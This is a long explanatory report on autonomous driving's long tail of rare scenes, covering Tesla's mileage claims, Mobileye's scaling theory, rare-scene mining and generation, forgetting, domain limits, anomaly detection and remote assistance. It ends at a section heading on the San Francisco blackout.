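In January 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that safe unsupervised driving needs roughly 10 billion miles of training data because reality has a "super long tail of complexity". CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* says he was responding to a discussion of NVIDIA's plans for self-driving cars. By then, Tesla customers had driven about 7.3 billion miles with Full Self-Driving, the company's Level 2 system, so by Musk's estimate a newcomer would be years behind.

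Tesla's fleet passed 10 billion miles in spring 2026, but customers still had to watch the road. Carscoops' *Musk Said 10 Billion Miles Would Crack ‘Safe Unsupervised’ FSD* reports a total of 10.03 billion miles, including 3.7 billion in cities, with about 29 million more added each day.

As of December 2026, Tesla operates robotaxis without a human supervisor in several US cities. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) reports 3.1 million driverless miles between January 22 and October 18. On December 2, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not make clear whether this includes supervised driving. The robotaxis' area in Austin now covers 690 square miles, though Teslarati's *Tesla expands Austin Robotaxi geofence to include major suburbs* (2026) says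 highway driving there is still to come. Ehsan's *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (2026) reports that on December 3 Musk told shareholders he was 99% confident that unsupervised driving would work everywhere on Earth in 2027.

Tesla reports no injuries in 3.1 million driverless miles. At the human rate of 77 injuries per 100 million miles, that distance would produce about 2.4 injuries on average, and none about 9% of the time. Tesla compares itself with a much higher human rate, which would give 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance and make zero far less likely by chance. The result is encouraging on either comparison, but it comes from selected areas, so it is weak evidence about driving everywhere.

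These events give little support to Musk's figure of 10 billion miles as a threshold. Tesla began driverless operation before its fleet reached that distance, and still hasn't extended driverless operation to customers' cars. Waymo, which runs a larger driverless service, has driven about 2% of that distance without a driver.

The figure is also hard to test. CleanTechnica asks whether miles with old software count, and whether the target includes places with snow. Tesla's total counts miles the software drove under supervision, so no human was demonstrating how to drive for most of them. The total also doesn't show how many miles Tesla recorded or used for training. In the worked example of a million equally rare kinds of scene, 10 billion miles still left 37% unseen.

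Waymo, Tesla's competitor, doubts Tesla's approach of developing driver assistance into full self-driving. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, reports that Waymo calls this idea a "false summit".

### Why rare scenes may need so much data

The most detailed argument against relying on scale comes from Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving technology. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue that data from ordinary driving obscures what a model could learn from rare scenes. Their argument is related to Liu and Feng's "curse of rarity", but they attribute the problem to common scenes that have more than one right answer.

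They imagine a dataset in which 90% of the examples show a common scene with two equally good actions, such as waiting behind a cyclist or passing. Each recording shows only one of the two, as if the driver had tossed a coin. The other 10% show rare scenes, each with a single right action. Let p be the share of examples that show one particular rare scene, T the number of examples the model has trained on, and d the number of values that describe each scene to the network.

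Think of the network's response to the rare scene as a dial. Each time the scene appears, training turns the dial one step in the right direction. The scene appears about p × T times, so:

signal ≈ p × T

The common examples also move the dial. Even after the model has learned that waiting and passing are equally good, a recording of a driver who waits pushes it towards waiting, and a recording of a driver who passes pushes it back. Each push has length about 1 and a random direction in d dimensions. The squares of its d components add up to about 1, so they average about 1/d, and the push typically moves the dial by about 1/√d.

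These pushes are as likely to turn the dial one way as the other, so they partly cancel. When random pushes add up, their average squares add. After T examples the expected square of the total is about T × 1/d, which gives:

noise ≈ √(T/d)

Dividing the signal by the noise gives:

signal / noise ≈ p × T / √(T/d) = p × √(T × d)

The model can learn the scene reliably once this ratio reaches about 1, which happens when:

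T ≈ 1 / (d × p²)

Suppose one example in a million shows a particular scene, and d is 1,000. The model then needs 1 / (1,000 × 0.000001²) = 1 billion examples. The scene appears in 1,000 of them, and the noise is √(1,000,000,000 / 1,000), which is also 1,000. Waymo's study had 541 million examples, so a billion is feasible.

A scene ten times rarer needs 100 billion examples, a hundred times as many. It appears a tenth as often, and the model needs ten times as many appearances to learn it because more noise builds up between them.

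Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua extend this to a whole tail of rare scenes, in which the frequency of the i-th most common one is proportional to 1/i^β. A lower β means a heavier tail, with more of the driving spread over very rare scenes. The error then falls with an exponent of:

a = (β − 1) / (2β)

With β = 2, the exponent is 0.25, and halving the error takes 16 times as much data. With β = 1.25, it is 0.1, and halving the error takes 1,024 times as much.

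### Testing the argument

The mathematics is sound for the case it describes, but real driving models differ from that case, mainly because it assumes that rare scenes have nothing in common. The right response to each scene can be chosen at random, so learning one never helps with another. Zheng and colleagues' model, however, transferred skills to types of scenario it had not trained on. The models in *Fail2Drive* also coped much better when an unfamiliar object called for a response they already knew. The argument therefore fits scenes that demand a new response better than scenes that only look new.

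Noise is only part of the reason progress is slow. Even without noise, a scene has to appear in the training data at least once, which takes about 1/p examples. With β = 1.25, that requirement alone would limit the exponent to 0.2, and noise halves it to 0.1. For a scene that makes up more than one in d examples, the formula requires less than one sighting, so noise is no obstacle.

The ambiguity is realistic for planning a path, where several choices are often reasonable, but less so for detecting objects, since a clearly visible pedestrian has one correct label. Training that accepts several good paths should reduce the noise.

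The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, which applies the same step size to every adjustable number in the network. It does not cover AdamW, a common method that Waymo's researchers used, which adapts the step for each number to that number's recent history. The derivation also assumes a network with a single hidden layer. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deeper networks do even worse.

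Their comparison with real models contains a mistake. They attribute exponents below 0.1 to the "Chinchilla law", which comes from a study of language models by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). At an exponent of 0.1, reducing the error to a hundredth takes:

100^(1/0.1) = 10²⁰ times as much data

But Hoffmann and colleagues fitted an exponent of about 0.28 for data, plus a floor. The lower numbers resemble those in an earlier study by Kaplan and colleagues, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which fitted about 0.095 for data without a floor. With the Chinchilla exponent, reducing the part of the error above the floor to a hundredth takes:

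100^(1/0.28) ≈ 10⁷ times as much data

The two driving studies give different answers again.

| Study | Subject | Exponent for data | Floor in the fit | Data needed to cut the error above any floor to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | Language | 0.095 | No | 10²¹ times |
| Zheng and colleagues | Driving | 0.188 | No | 4 × 10¹⁰ times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Language | 0.28 | Yes | 10⁷ times |
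| Naumann and colleagues | Driving | 0.396 | Yes | 10⁵ times |

A higher exponent doesn't always mean that more data will help more. In the NVIDIA study, only about 7% of the error at 8,192 hours was above the floor, so even 100,000 times as much data would leave most of the error in place.

The correction removes 13 zeros from Mobileye's figure but still leaves an impractical number of miles. Ten million times Waymo's 5.6 million miles is 56 trillion miles, which would take Tesla's fleet more than 5,000 years at its spring 2026 pace. The correction does more to weaken the claim that the theory explains what researchers observe. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua get an exponent of 0.1 by setting β to 1.25, and they don't measure β in driving data. Setting β to about 2.3 would give 0.28, so matching one exponent is weak evidence for the theory.

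*Driving The Long Tail*, a companion essay by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), uses the same low exponents to make the case for Meteor, Mobileye's tool for finding failures. Mobileye's commercial interest is a reason to check its numbers, as with Waymo's and Tesla's, but the central point does not depend on them. If the data needed rises with 1/p², then making a rare scene ten times as common in training cuts the number of examples needed by a factor of 100. The improvement from Li Auto's 1,926 extra recordings is consistent with this, though the test is too small to confirm the inverse-square relationship.

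### When miles stop paying

Most of these curves describe an average error, which can keep falling after progress on rare scenes has stopped. Suppose that a model is off by 0.50 metres in ordinary scenes and 4.00 metres in the rare scenes that make up 1% of its test. If doubling the data cuts the ordinary error to 0.44 metres and leaves the rare one unchanged:

average before = (0.99 × 0.50) + (0.01 × 4.00) = 0.535 metres

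average after = (0.99 × 0.44) + (0.01 × 4.00) = 0.476 metres

The average has improved by 11%, about what Li Auto's curve predicts for a doubling, but the car handles flooded roads no better than before.

A team can estimate how far more miles will help by training the same model on a quarter, half and all of its training recordings, then comparing the error on each kind of rare scene separately. The test scenes should come from places that are not in the training data. The team should also repeat the comparison with a larger model and run the tests in closed loop, where the model's driving affects what happens next.

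| What happens as the data grows | Likely explanation | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| Errors fall on ordinary and rare scenes | The model is still learning from ordinary miles | Keep collecting, if the cost is acceptable |
| Errors fall on ordinary scenes only | The data has too few useful rare examples | Collect or generate those scenes |
| Errors stay flat, but a larger model does better | The model is too small | Enlarge the model before buying more data |
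| Open-loop errors fall, but closed-loop failures do not | The car drifts, uses shortcuts or finds the simulator unfamiliar | Change the training or the test |

Rao and colleagues' forecasting model, SAML, is a real example of the first pattern. Halving its training data hurt its forecasts most in the hardest cases, so the removed data had been helping most with those cases.

The test needs enough rare scenes to show whether the model has improved. If a model fails in 20 of 100 scenes, that 20% has a typical error of 4 percentage points due to chance. A real improvement to 18% would be too small to detect, and the team might stop adding miles that were still helping. Running both versions of the model on the same scenes makes small changes easier to see, but finding no improvement on a few dozen scenes is still weak evidence that more miles won't help.

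Nobody can plot an error curve for a kind of scene that has never been recorded, so the team has to judge the value of more miles by how often new kinds still turn up. If they keep appearing at a steady rate, ordinary miles are still worth driving to discover what to collect, even after training on those miles has stopped improving the model.

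## Finding rare scenes and generating new ones

A team that knows its car drives badly around horse riders needs more examples of them. It can find these in existing recordings or generate them by computer. To find them, software flags unusual moments in the fleet's recordings, engineers search the archive for similar ones, and people and software label the results. The team then retrains the model with extra weight on the rare scenes, tests it again, and repeats the process.

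### Flagging unusual moments

A large fleet records more driving than anyone can watch, so software sorts the recordings first. For WOD-E2E, Xu and colleagues at Waymo wrote rules to find events in categories such as construction, cyclists and debris, and applied them to labels that the company's software had already attached to its recordings. One rule finds vehicles that cut aggressively into the car's lane, and another finds roadworks that force a change of route. The team also used Google's Gemini model to search for unusual objects.

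The robotaxi developer Motional looks for difficult scenes. For *nuReasoning*, Gemini scored 30-second clips from 1 to 10, and those that scored at least 5 went to human experts. An unusual object counted only if it changed what the car did, so a cow that made the car brake would qualify but one standing in a field would not. This rule keeps the clips relevant to driving, but it also leaves out strange objects that a car should ignore, and a model has to learn when not to react.

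The experts confirmed 82% of Gemini's selections, while Waymo's reviewers kept about 30% of the selections they reviewed. The figures are hard to compare because Motional's engineers had already filtered the logs, and neither shows how many rare scenes the software missed. The companies also used different thresholds for rarity. *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning* (Kannan, 2026) reports that Motional selected 105 hours out of 10,000, or about 1%. Waymo kept about 0.03% of its miles.

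After finding rare scenes, companies label them. Waymo's labellers mark the earliest moment when the event is clearly visible. A model proposes up to 64 paths from that moment, software narrows them to about a dozen, and the labellers choose three to score. Motional's labels record what the car did, why, and whether other actions would have been safe. Gemini drafts these labels and experts check them. The experts agreed with 85% of the drafts about the car's decision and 76% of those about the alternatives, so a team that skipped this check would train its model on many wrong labels.

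Training on a broad collection of rare scenes does not guarantee a large improvement. When Xu and colleagues further trained a simple driving model on WOD-E2E, its average rating on difficult scenes rose only from 7.14 to 7.22 out of 10. The dataset's training portion has 2,037 clips across 11 categories, so most kinds of scene probably have few examples.

### Searching an archive by description

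To search by description, engineers use a model that has trained on pictures with captions. It turns any picture or phrase into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Training makes the lists for a picture and its caption point in similar directions, as if each list were an arrow. The team computes embeddings for its whole archive once. A search for "person on crutches" then needs only one more, and the software ranks every image by:

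similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a is the phrase's list and b is the image's list. The term a · b is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two arrows. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Measuring what such a search misses requires knowing every image it should have found. For *SearchAD*, Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) therefore had people inspect all 423,798 images drawn from 11 existing driving datasets. The inspectors looked for 90 rare classes, such as wheelchairs, deer and firefighters. The work took eight months at more than a minute per image, or over 7,000 hours in total. Each of the 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation images, and some appear in fewer than 50.

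They scored each search by its average precision. Suppose three images contain a wheelchair and the search ranks them 1st, 4th and 10th. At those ranks, the share of results so far that are correct is 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, so:

average precision = (1 + 0.5 + 0.3) / 3 = 60%

The best of eight text searches averaged 14.27% across the 90 classes, but only 4.12% on unusual road signs. Searching with example pictures did worse, averaging 8.31% at best. Some mistakes were near misses, such as returning medical vehicles for medical staff or dirty windscreens for fog. Many of the objects are also tiny, often less than 28 pixels across.

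These searches are still useful for collecting training data. If 20 of the roughly 79,000 test images show a certain class, the best search, at its average rate, would return three or four of them in its top 20 results. Twenty random images would almost certainly contain none. A person can quickly discard the wrong results. But a team whose search finds no wheelchairs, for example, cannot conclude that its archive has none.

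### How Meteor names a failure

Somebody normally has to decide what to search for. Mobileye's Meteor automates that step, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe how it works.

Mobileye first indexes millions of hours of driving. A vision-language model describes each clip in about 120 words, scores its rarity, visibility and complexity, and notes details such as the weather and the number of lanes. Meteor then analyzes training scenes in which the current model fails and proposes a cause. In one example, it proposed that the model gave too little weight to a person unless the head, torso and legs were all visible together. Meteor turned this into search queries such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood".

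Meteor then checks whether the failure repeats. It retrieves matching clips, selects the most informative ones and runs the model on them. If the error is significantly higher than average, Meteor accepts the explanation and sends the clips to training. Otherwise it treats the original failure as a one-off. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) gives a second example, low obstacles that blend into the road surface. A companion simulator called Genario generates these obstacles in other shapes, positions and weather.

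The check can work even when the search is poor. Suppose a model fails in 5% of ordinary scenes and 50% of scenes with partly hidden people, and only a fifth of the retrieved clips show such a person:

failure rate on retrieved clips = (0.2 × 50%) + (0.8 × 5%) = 14%

In 200 clips, the team would see about 28 failures, nearly three times the 10 it would see at the ordinary rate. But it would badly underestimate the real failure rate of 50% unless somebody removed the irrelevant clips.

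Starting from failures in the training set misses scenes that nobody recorded. It can also miss rare scenes that were recorded, because the model may have memorised its few examples and show no error on them, although it would fail on a new one. Running the same analysis on recordings held back from training would catch these memorised scenes but still miss the unrecorded ones.

### The worst scenario and the ordinary average

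Meteor also changes what training tries to minimise:

ordinary objective = average error over all examples

Meteor's objective = the highest average error of any named scenario, where each average covers that scenario's variants

The table uses invented failure rates to show the difference.

| Scenario | Share of driving | Failure rate | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | 99% | 1% | 0.990% |
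| Passing roadworks | 0.99% | 10% | 0.099% |
| Motorcyclist lying in the road | 0.01% | 80% | 0.008% |

The ordinary average failure rate is 1.097%. Eliminating every failure in the motorcyclist scenario would lower it only to 1.089%, so ordinary training puts little weight on that scenario. Meteor's objective is the failure rate in the worst scenario, currently 80% for the motorcyclist, and only better performance there can reduce it. Once that rate falls below 10%, roadworks become the worst scenario and training shifts to them.

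The averaging within each scenario limits the effect of bad labels. One wrong label among 50 variants of a scenario changes that scenario's failure rate by at most 2 percentage points. An older method called boosting repeatedly gives more weight to the examples a model gets wrong, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe it as minimizing the largest error on any single example. With boosting, one mislabelled frame can dominate training, because it gains weight each time the model disagrees with its label.

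Taken literally, Meteor's objective ignores how often a scenario occurs and how much harm it causes. It could also get stuck on a scenario that training can't fix, so engineers would have to exclude such scenarios or rank them by risk.

Mobileye's two posts describe the method but give no measured results. Evidence for concentrating on rare scenes has to come from other sources, such as Li Auto's test with extra recordings of one difficult manoeuvre.

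### Building scenes in a simulator

When the archive has too few examples, engineers can build the scene in a simulator such as CARLA. They control every detail, but the images look less real than recordings, and the other road users usually follow simple rules or repeat recorded movements.

*Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to control some of the other road users in a simulator. Each model receives a written role and a description of its surroundings. Every two seconds, a model controlling a pedestrian selects a direction, a speed and sometimes an action, such as picking up an object or getting into a car. The simulator turns these choices into realistic movement. The researchers designed more than 50 types of scenario by hand and placed them in real street layouts to produce over 230 scenarios.

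They used the scenarios to test planners trained only on ordinary driving data. The best planner, which combines rules with learning, scored 0.651 on the scenarios most likely to cause collisions. Diffusion Planner made the most progress along its route but had a safety score of only 0.425.

To save computing time, the collision tests replay pre-generated pedestrian movements, so the pedestrians do not react to the car under test. The language models also sometimes fail to act out their roles; in a check of ten scenario types, they carried out the intended behaviour 88.9% of the time.

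### Rebuilding scenes from dashcam video

Ordinary dashcams record many more places than robotaxis do, but a single camera can't determine scale, because a small object nearby can look the same as a large one further away. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) solves this by matching dashcam video to Google Street View images with known positions. The software then finds the vehicles, cones and barriers, places them in three dimensions and adds a public street map. This produced 4,244 work-zone scenes from 17 US cities, in which a simulated car can choose its own path.

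Checking so many scenes by hand would be slow, so the researchers replay the human driver's path in the simulator. The real drive ended without incident, so a low score suggests an error in the reconstruction or the map. About half of the scenes, 2,201, scored above 90 out of 100 and passed. This filter may also discard difficult scenes that the software rebuilt correctly. On a set of hard scenes from nuPlan, a dataset recorded with professional equipment, human drives averaged only 85 in the same kind of check.

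The scenes that passed were hard for planners that had not trained on them. Three learned planners scored between 17.7 and 32.7, a rule-based planner scored 53.0, and a hybrid of rules and learning scored 57.5. The planners received the positions of all objects, so errors in detecting objects cannot explain the low scores. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar work-zone layouts are the main difficulty and that learned planners would benefit from more examples of them.

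### Generating scenes with a world model

A world model can generate scenes that no camera recorded. *M4World* (Cheng, Ye et al., 2026) describes one from the Chinese delivery company Meituan and its academic partners. The model starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a video remains. A user controls the video with a street map, the car's path and a description of the weather. The user also gives each object a position, a category, a reference picture and a written description. The model produces matching views from up to ten cameras, along with lidar readings. The paper cites similar systems from other companies, Wayve's GAIA-2 and NVIDIA's OmniDreams, the second of which is designed for real-time closed-loop simulation.

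Researchers tested M4World on lorries carrying large trees, whose branches hide almost the whole lorry from behind. Hundreds of thousands of hours of driving footage contained fewer than five clips of such lorries. The researchers used M4World to generate 500 ten-second clips and added them to 50,000 real ones, then trained an object detector with and without the generated clips.

| Training data | Tree lorries found | Score on ordinary objects |
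|---|---|---|
| 50,000 real clips | 1.0% | 66.7% |
| The same, plus 500 generated clips | 69.7% | 66.8% |

This is a large effect from about 1% more data. The generated lorries were realistic enough to teach the detector to find real ones, and its performance on ordinary objects did not get worse. However, the test had only 99 labelled lorries, and many of those labels probably show the same vehicle at different moments, because so few real clips were available. The study measured only detection. Finding out whether a car would plan a better path behind such a lorry requires a closed-loop test, which Cheng and colleagues leave to future work.

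### Testing synthetic data in closed loop

In *OpenLongTail*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) did run closed-loop tests, though they generated less of each scene. They started with real front-camera video of rare events, but Alpamayo R1, the driving model they wanted to train, also needs side views, which a dashcam does not record. Their system works out the car's path from the video, estimates the distance to everything in view and moves the visible parts to where they would appear in the side cameras. A video model fills in the rest. The rare event itself is therefore usually real, and only the side views are synthetic.

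They then tested Alpamayo R1 in AlpaSim, an NVIDIA simulator that rebuilds real streets and redraws the camera images as the car moves.

| Extra training | Driving score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 random examples | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| Random examples and rare clips with real side views | 0.764 | 0% |
| Random examples and rare clips with generated side views | 0.748 | 0% |
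| The row above, plus converted Waymo clips | 0.748 | 5.6% |

The random examples account for about four-fifths of the improvement in both columns. Some of that may come from adapting the model to the cameras and roads in the test, which almost any extra driving data would do. Without the second row, all of the improvement would seem to come from the rare clips.

The further gain from rare clips is less certain. Liu and colleagues describe 53 test events, but the collision rates fit a total of about 18, since 11.1% is two out of 18 and 5.6% is one. If that is the right number, a model with a true collision rate of 11.1% would still complete the test without a collision about 12% of the time. The small difference between real and generated side views is more encouraging, because it suggests a company could train a model on dashcam video almost as well as on its own multi-camera recordings.

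More rare clips did not always help. Adding the Waymo clips improved the scores for unusual vehicles, cyclists and work zones, but the score at complex junctions fell from 0.747 to 0.699. The NVIDIA clips had 671 examples of junctions where cones or closures overrode the normal lanes, and 62 where a person directed traffic. The Waymo clips had 52 examples of the first kind and none of the second, and most of their "complex junctions" were more regular.

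### Gaps in the generator

A world model also learns from recordings, so it can have the same gaps as the car. Cheng and colleagues found that general driving data did not give M4World reliable control over rare objects. To generate tree lorries, they had to train it further on the few real clips they had, mixed equally with ordinary driving. A team without any real clips could not do this step. They also replaced a bus with a tree lorry in a single image and had the model continue the video, but they show only examples of the results.

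Generated objects also differ from what the user asked for. Cheng and colleagues used a vision-language model to check whether each object matched its reference picture. By this measure, 62.7% of M4World's objects matched, compared with 87.0% of objects in real footage and 13.4% of those from an earlier generator. Errors in how things move may be harder to spot. If the recordings contain no car sliding on ice, the generator has little basis for showing how one slides, and a driving model could learn the wrong response from a convincing video.

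Somebody also has to think of the scene. Gu and colleagues wrote their characters' roles by hand, and Cheng and colleagues adapted their generator to one rare object at a time. Kannan says nobody can think up every edge case and plan a response to it, and gives this as a reason to train models that can reason about new situations. Meteor can identify a problem without human help, but only after the model has failed in a recorded scene. Generation therefore helps most with kinds of scene that have too few examples, and does little for kinds that nobody has seen or imagined.

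### Forgetting old skills

Training a model on new cases can make it worse at what it already does well, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. All of the model's skills depend on the same adjustable numbers, so training can weaken an old skill if none of the examples require it.

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, an April 2026 study, measured it in driving models that start from general vision-language models. They collected 1,000 images of rare road scenes and asked each model to name the objects that mattered. Another language model gave one point for an object that the answer clearly identified and half a point for a vague mention. They then compared each driving model with the general model it came from:

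share retained = score after driving training / score before it

For RecogDrive-8B, this is 41.3 / 55.2, or about 75%, the best of nine driving models. The worst kept about 30%. The table shows three of the nine, with their scores on questions about traffic.

| Driving model | Sources of driving data | Objects named, before and after | Traffic questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RecogDrive-8B | 13 datasets | 55.2 → 41.3 | 42.4 → 45.5 |
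| ImpromptuVLA-7B | One dataset with 8 sources | 47.7 → 32.2 | 31.0 → 46.3 |
| Mini-Intern-DriveLM | One dataset | 37.1 → 13.3 | 30.0 → 33.1 |

All three models became better at answering questions about traffic but named fewer of the unusual objects. Testing only the traffic questions would have missed this loss, which matters because broad general knowledge is the main reason to start from such a model. Models trained on more varied driving data tended to forget less, although other differences between the models may explain this.

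The test scores a model's written answers and does not measure its driving. Driving training may have taught some models to give shorter answers, which would lower their scores even if they still recognised the objects. In one of Mao and colleagues' examples, RecogDrive overlooked kerbs and rocks that its original model had recognised, and it planned an unsafe path. One chosen example does not show how often this happens.

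Mao and colleagues found a partial remedy. They left the original network unchanged and added small modules, with a selector that picks the modules to suit each scene. This kept 79% of the original score, compared with 64% when they retrained the whole network on the same data. It also scored higher on traffic questions, at 41.0 against 35.4. Retraining only a small add-on did not solve the problem by itself, since six models they trained this way kept between 43% and 71%.

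A simpler precaution is to keep ordinary examples in the training mix, as Cheng and colleagues did with their 50,000 real clips. The team should also retest scenes that the car already handled well and test new examples of the kind of scene it just trained on. The new examples should come from events that are not in the training data, so that information does not leak into the test.

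## Limiting where the car drives and giving it a safe way out

Some gaps will remain no matter how much data a team records or generates. A developer can still keep the car away from conditions it handles badly, and give it a way to detect an unfamiliar scene and respond safely. Waymo does both, and a blackout and a series of floods have shown how well these measures work.

### Shrinking the domain

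A company or a regulator can restrict the operational design domain by area, road type or weather. Until November 2025, California's permit limited Waymo's robotaxis in the north of the state to the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose. The state then allowed them throughout the Bay Area, in Sacramento and in nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). Limits by area are the easiest to enforce, because engineers can leave roads outside the permitted area off the car's map.

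In November 2026, California limited Waymo's robotaxis by road type, banning them from freeways after incidents in construction zones. The ban will stay in place until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Losing freeways could change the robotaxis' routes, the length of rides and their cost compared with Uber or Lyft, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

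Limiting the car to certain weather is harder, because the weather can change during a drive. Bad weather also affects the sensors. Waymo (2022) lists reflections from wet roads, fog and rain that alter sensor data, and droplets, dirt and ice on the sensors themselves.

A small restriction can remove a lot of risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that heavy rain accounts for 2% of a fleet's miles and 40% of its serious failures. If the fleet stops driving in heavy rain, it keeps 98% of its miles and 60% of its failures:

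new failure rate / old failure rate = 0.60 / 0.98 ≈ 0.61

Giving up 2% of the service cuts the failure rate by 39%. But passengers notice that loss, since many people want a taxi because it is raining. In late 2025 Waymo gave more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County, or about 33,000 a day. A one-day pause in either place would probably cancel thousands of rides.

### Detecting an unseen scene

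A restriction works only if someone knows when an excluded condition is present, and it cannot exclude a condition nobody has thought of. Engineers therefore want the car to detect unfamiliar scenes as it drives. The model's own confidence is a poor guide because networks often classify unknown objects with high confidence. The main alternatives each score how unusual the scene is in a different way, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

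One way to detect an unfamiliar scene is to compare the plans of several networks, which often diverge there. Engineers train, say, five networks on the same recordings from different random starting points. On an ordinary street, the five might plan for the car to be 20.1, 19.8, 20.0, 20.3 and 19.8 metres ahead in two seconds, a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. At a flooded road, they might plan for 20, 19, 4, 0 and 17 metres, a standard deviation of 8.3 metres. The method takes up to five times the computing of a single network. It also fails when all five networks have learned the same shortcut, and it can raise a false alarm behind a cyclist, where some networks plan to wait and others to pass.

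Another method measures the distance from the training examples. Inside the network, each scene becomes a list of numbers, and engineers record the average and the usual spread of each number over the training data. In a simple version, which treats the numbers as independent:

distance² = Σ ((number − its average) / its usual spread)²

If two numbers describing a scene have averages of 5 and 40 and spreads of 1 and 10, a new scene with the values 9 and 45 has a squared distance of 4² + 0.5² = 16.25, or a distance of about 4. The first number contributes nearly all of this distance, because a difference of 4 from the average is large for a number that usually varies by 1. This measure can miss unfamiliar scenes because a network keeps mainly the information that helped in training. If it has learned to ignore the texture of the road surface, it can give a flooded road values close to those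 of a dry one.

A third score uses reconstruction error, from a network trained to compress images of ordinary driving into a short code and rebuild them. The network should rebuild unfamiliar objects badly, so comparing the original and rebuilt images pixel by pixel shows where those objects are. In practice, the error can be low for a dangerous sheet of smooth water, which is easy to rebuild, and high for a harmless tree with moving leaves.

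Engineers can also use a vision-language model to check whether anything in the scene calls for an unusual response. Of the four methods, only this one can draw directly on general knowledge, such as the fact that water under a bridge may be deep. But these models are slow, and they can describe things that are not there, as SimLingo did.

Results so far are modest. The methods that Montoya and colleagues tested correctly flagged at most about 14% of unknown objects. In Waymo's search for long-tail scenes, the miles that software flagged and reviewers then rejected made up about 0.08% of all miles searched, which gives a rough idea of the false alarm rate. However, that search used recordings that were already labeled, and it did not have to produce results within a second.

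### Why 1% is too many false alarms

A false-alarm rate of 1% per minute may sound low. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) gives figures that show what it would mean for a real fleet. In February 2026 the company had 3,000 cars, which drove more than 4 million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week. At an assumed average of 20 mph, 4 million miles take 200,000 hours, or 12 million minutes:

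12,000,000 minutes × 0.01 = 120,000 false alarms a week

Suppose the cars meet one rare scene every 10,000 miles, as in the earlier worked example, and the detector catches every one. It would then raise 400 real alarms a week.

| False alarms per minute of driving | False alarms a week | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 120,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 12,000 | 3% |
| 0.01% | 1,200 | 25% |
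| 0.0033% | 400 | 50% |

With a 1% false alarm rate, the detector raises almost one false alarm for every three rides. If the cars stop each time, they make 120,000 needless stops a week, many of them in traffic. If they ask a person instead, that person sees 300 false alarms for every real one and will probably start approving them without looking closely. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector can raise only one false alarm in 500 hours of driving.

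Research results often give the false-alarm rate per image, which makes it look even lower. A car that checks ten images a second checks 600 a minute, so a 1% rate means about six false alarms a minute if the errors are independent. Consecutive images are similar, so real errors tend to come in runs. To reduce false alarms, engineers can require the score to stay high for a full second before the alarm sounds, but a car at 40 mph travels 18 metres in that time.

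A milder response makes false alarms more tolerable. Slowing from 30 to 25 mph delays a passenger by a few seconds, so the car can slow down on weak evidence and save a full stop for strong evidence. But slowing may not be enough to keep people safe.

### Rules, a safe stop and a person to ask

Once the car has detected a problem, it can fall back on a written rule that does not depend on recognising the object. A common one limits the car's speed so that it can stop within the stretch of road it knows to be clear:

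(speed × reaction time) + speed² / (2 × braking) ≤ clear distance

At 40 mph (17.9 metres per second), a car that takes half a second to react and then slows by 4 metres per second each second on a wet road needs about 49 metres to stop. At 15 mph it needs about 9. A rule like this could have stopped TransFuser++ before it hit the wall that its lidar had measured. It would help less with a flood, because a camera shows the water's surface but not its depth. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) warns that water that looks shallow can hide stalled vehicles and washed-out pavement.

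If the car can't continue safely, it should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state. The term leaves open where the car may stop. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith argues that the international standard on automation levels should set a minimum for what counts. Smith considers a car properly Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for help. A car that pauses in a lane of moving traffic, in a way a human driver would not, is arguably only Level 3, which requires a person to be ready to take over.

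The last resort is remote assistance, in which staff respond to a car's requests for information or suggest a path. Waymo says its agents "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). They work from Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, with about 70 on duty at a time, or one for every 43 cars. Only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped car.

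This arrangement lets one person support many cars, because most cars need no help at any given moment. It also leaves the driving software to decide whether to follow the advice. Senator Edward Markey asked seven US companies about their remote staff, and all seven claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office (2026) says that a federal investigation casts doubt on this claim, because a remote worker had given a Waymo car a wrong answer about a school bus. Markey's inquiry also found that connection delays varied between companies, and that each company decides for itself how much delay is safe.

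### The San Francisco blackout

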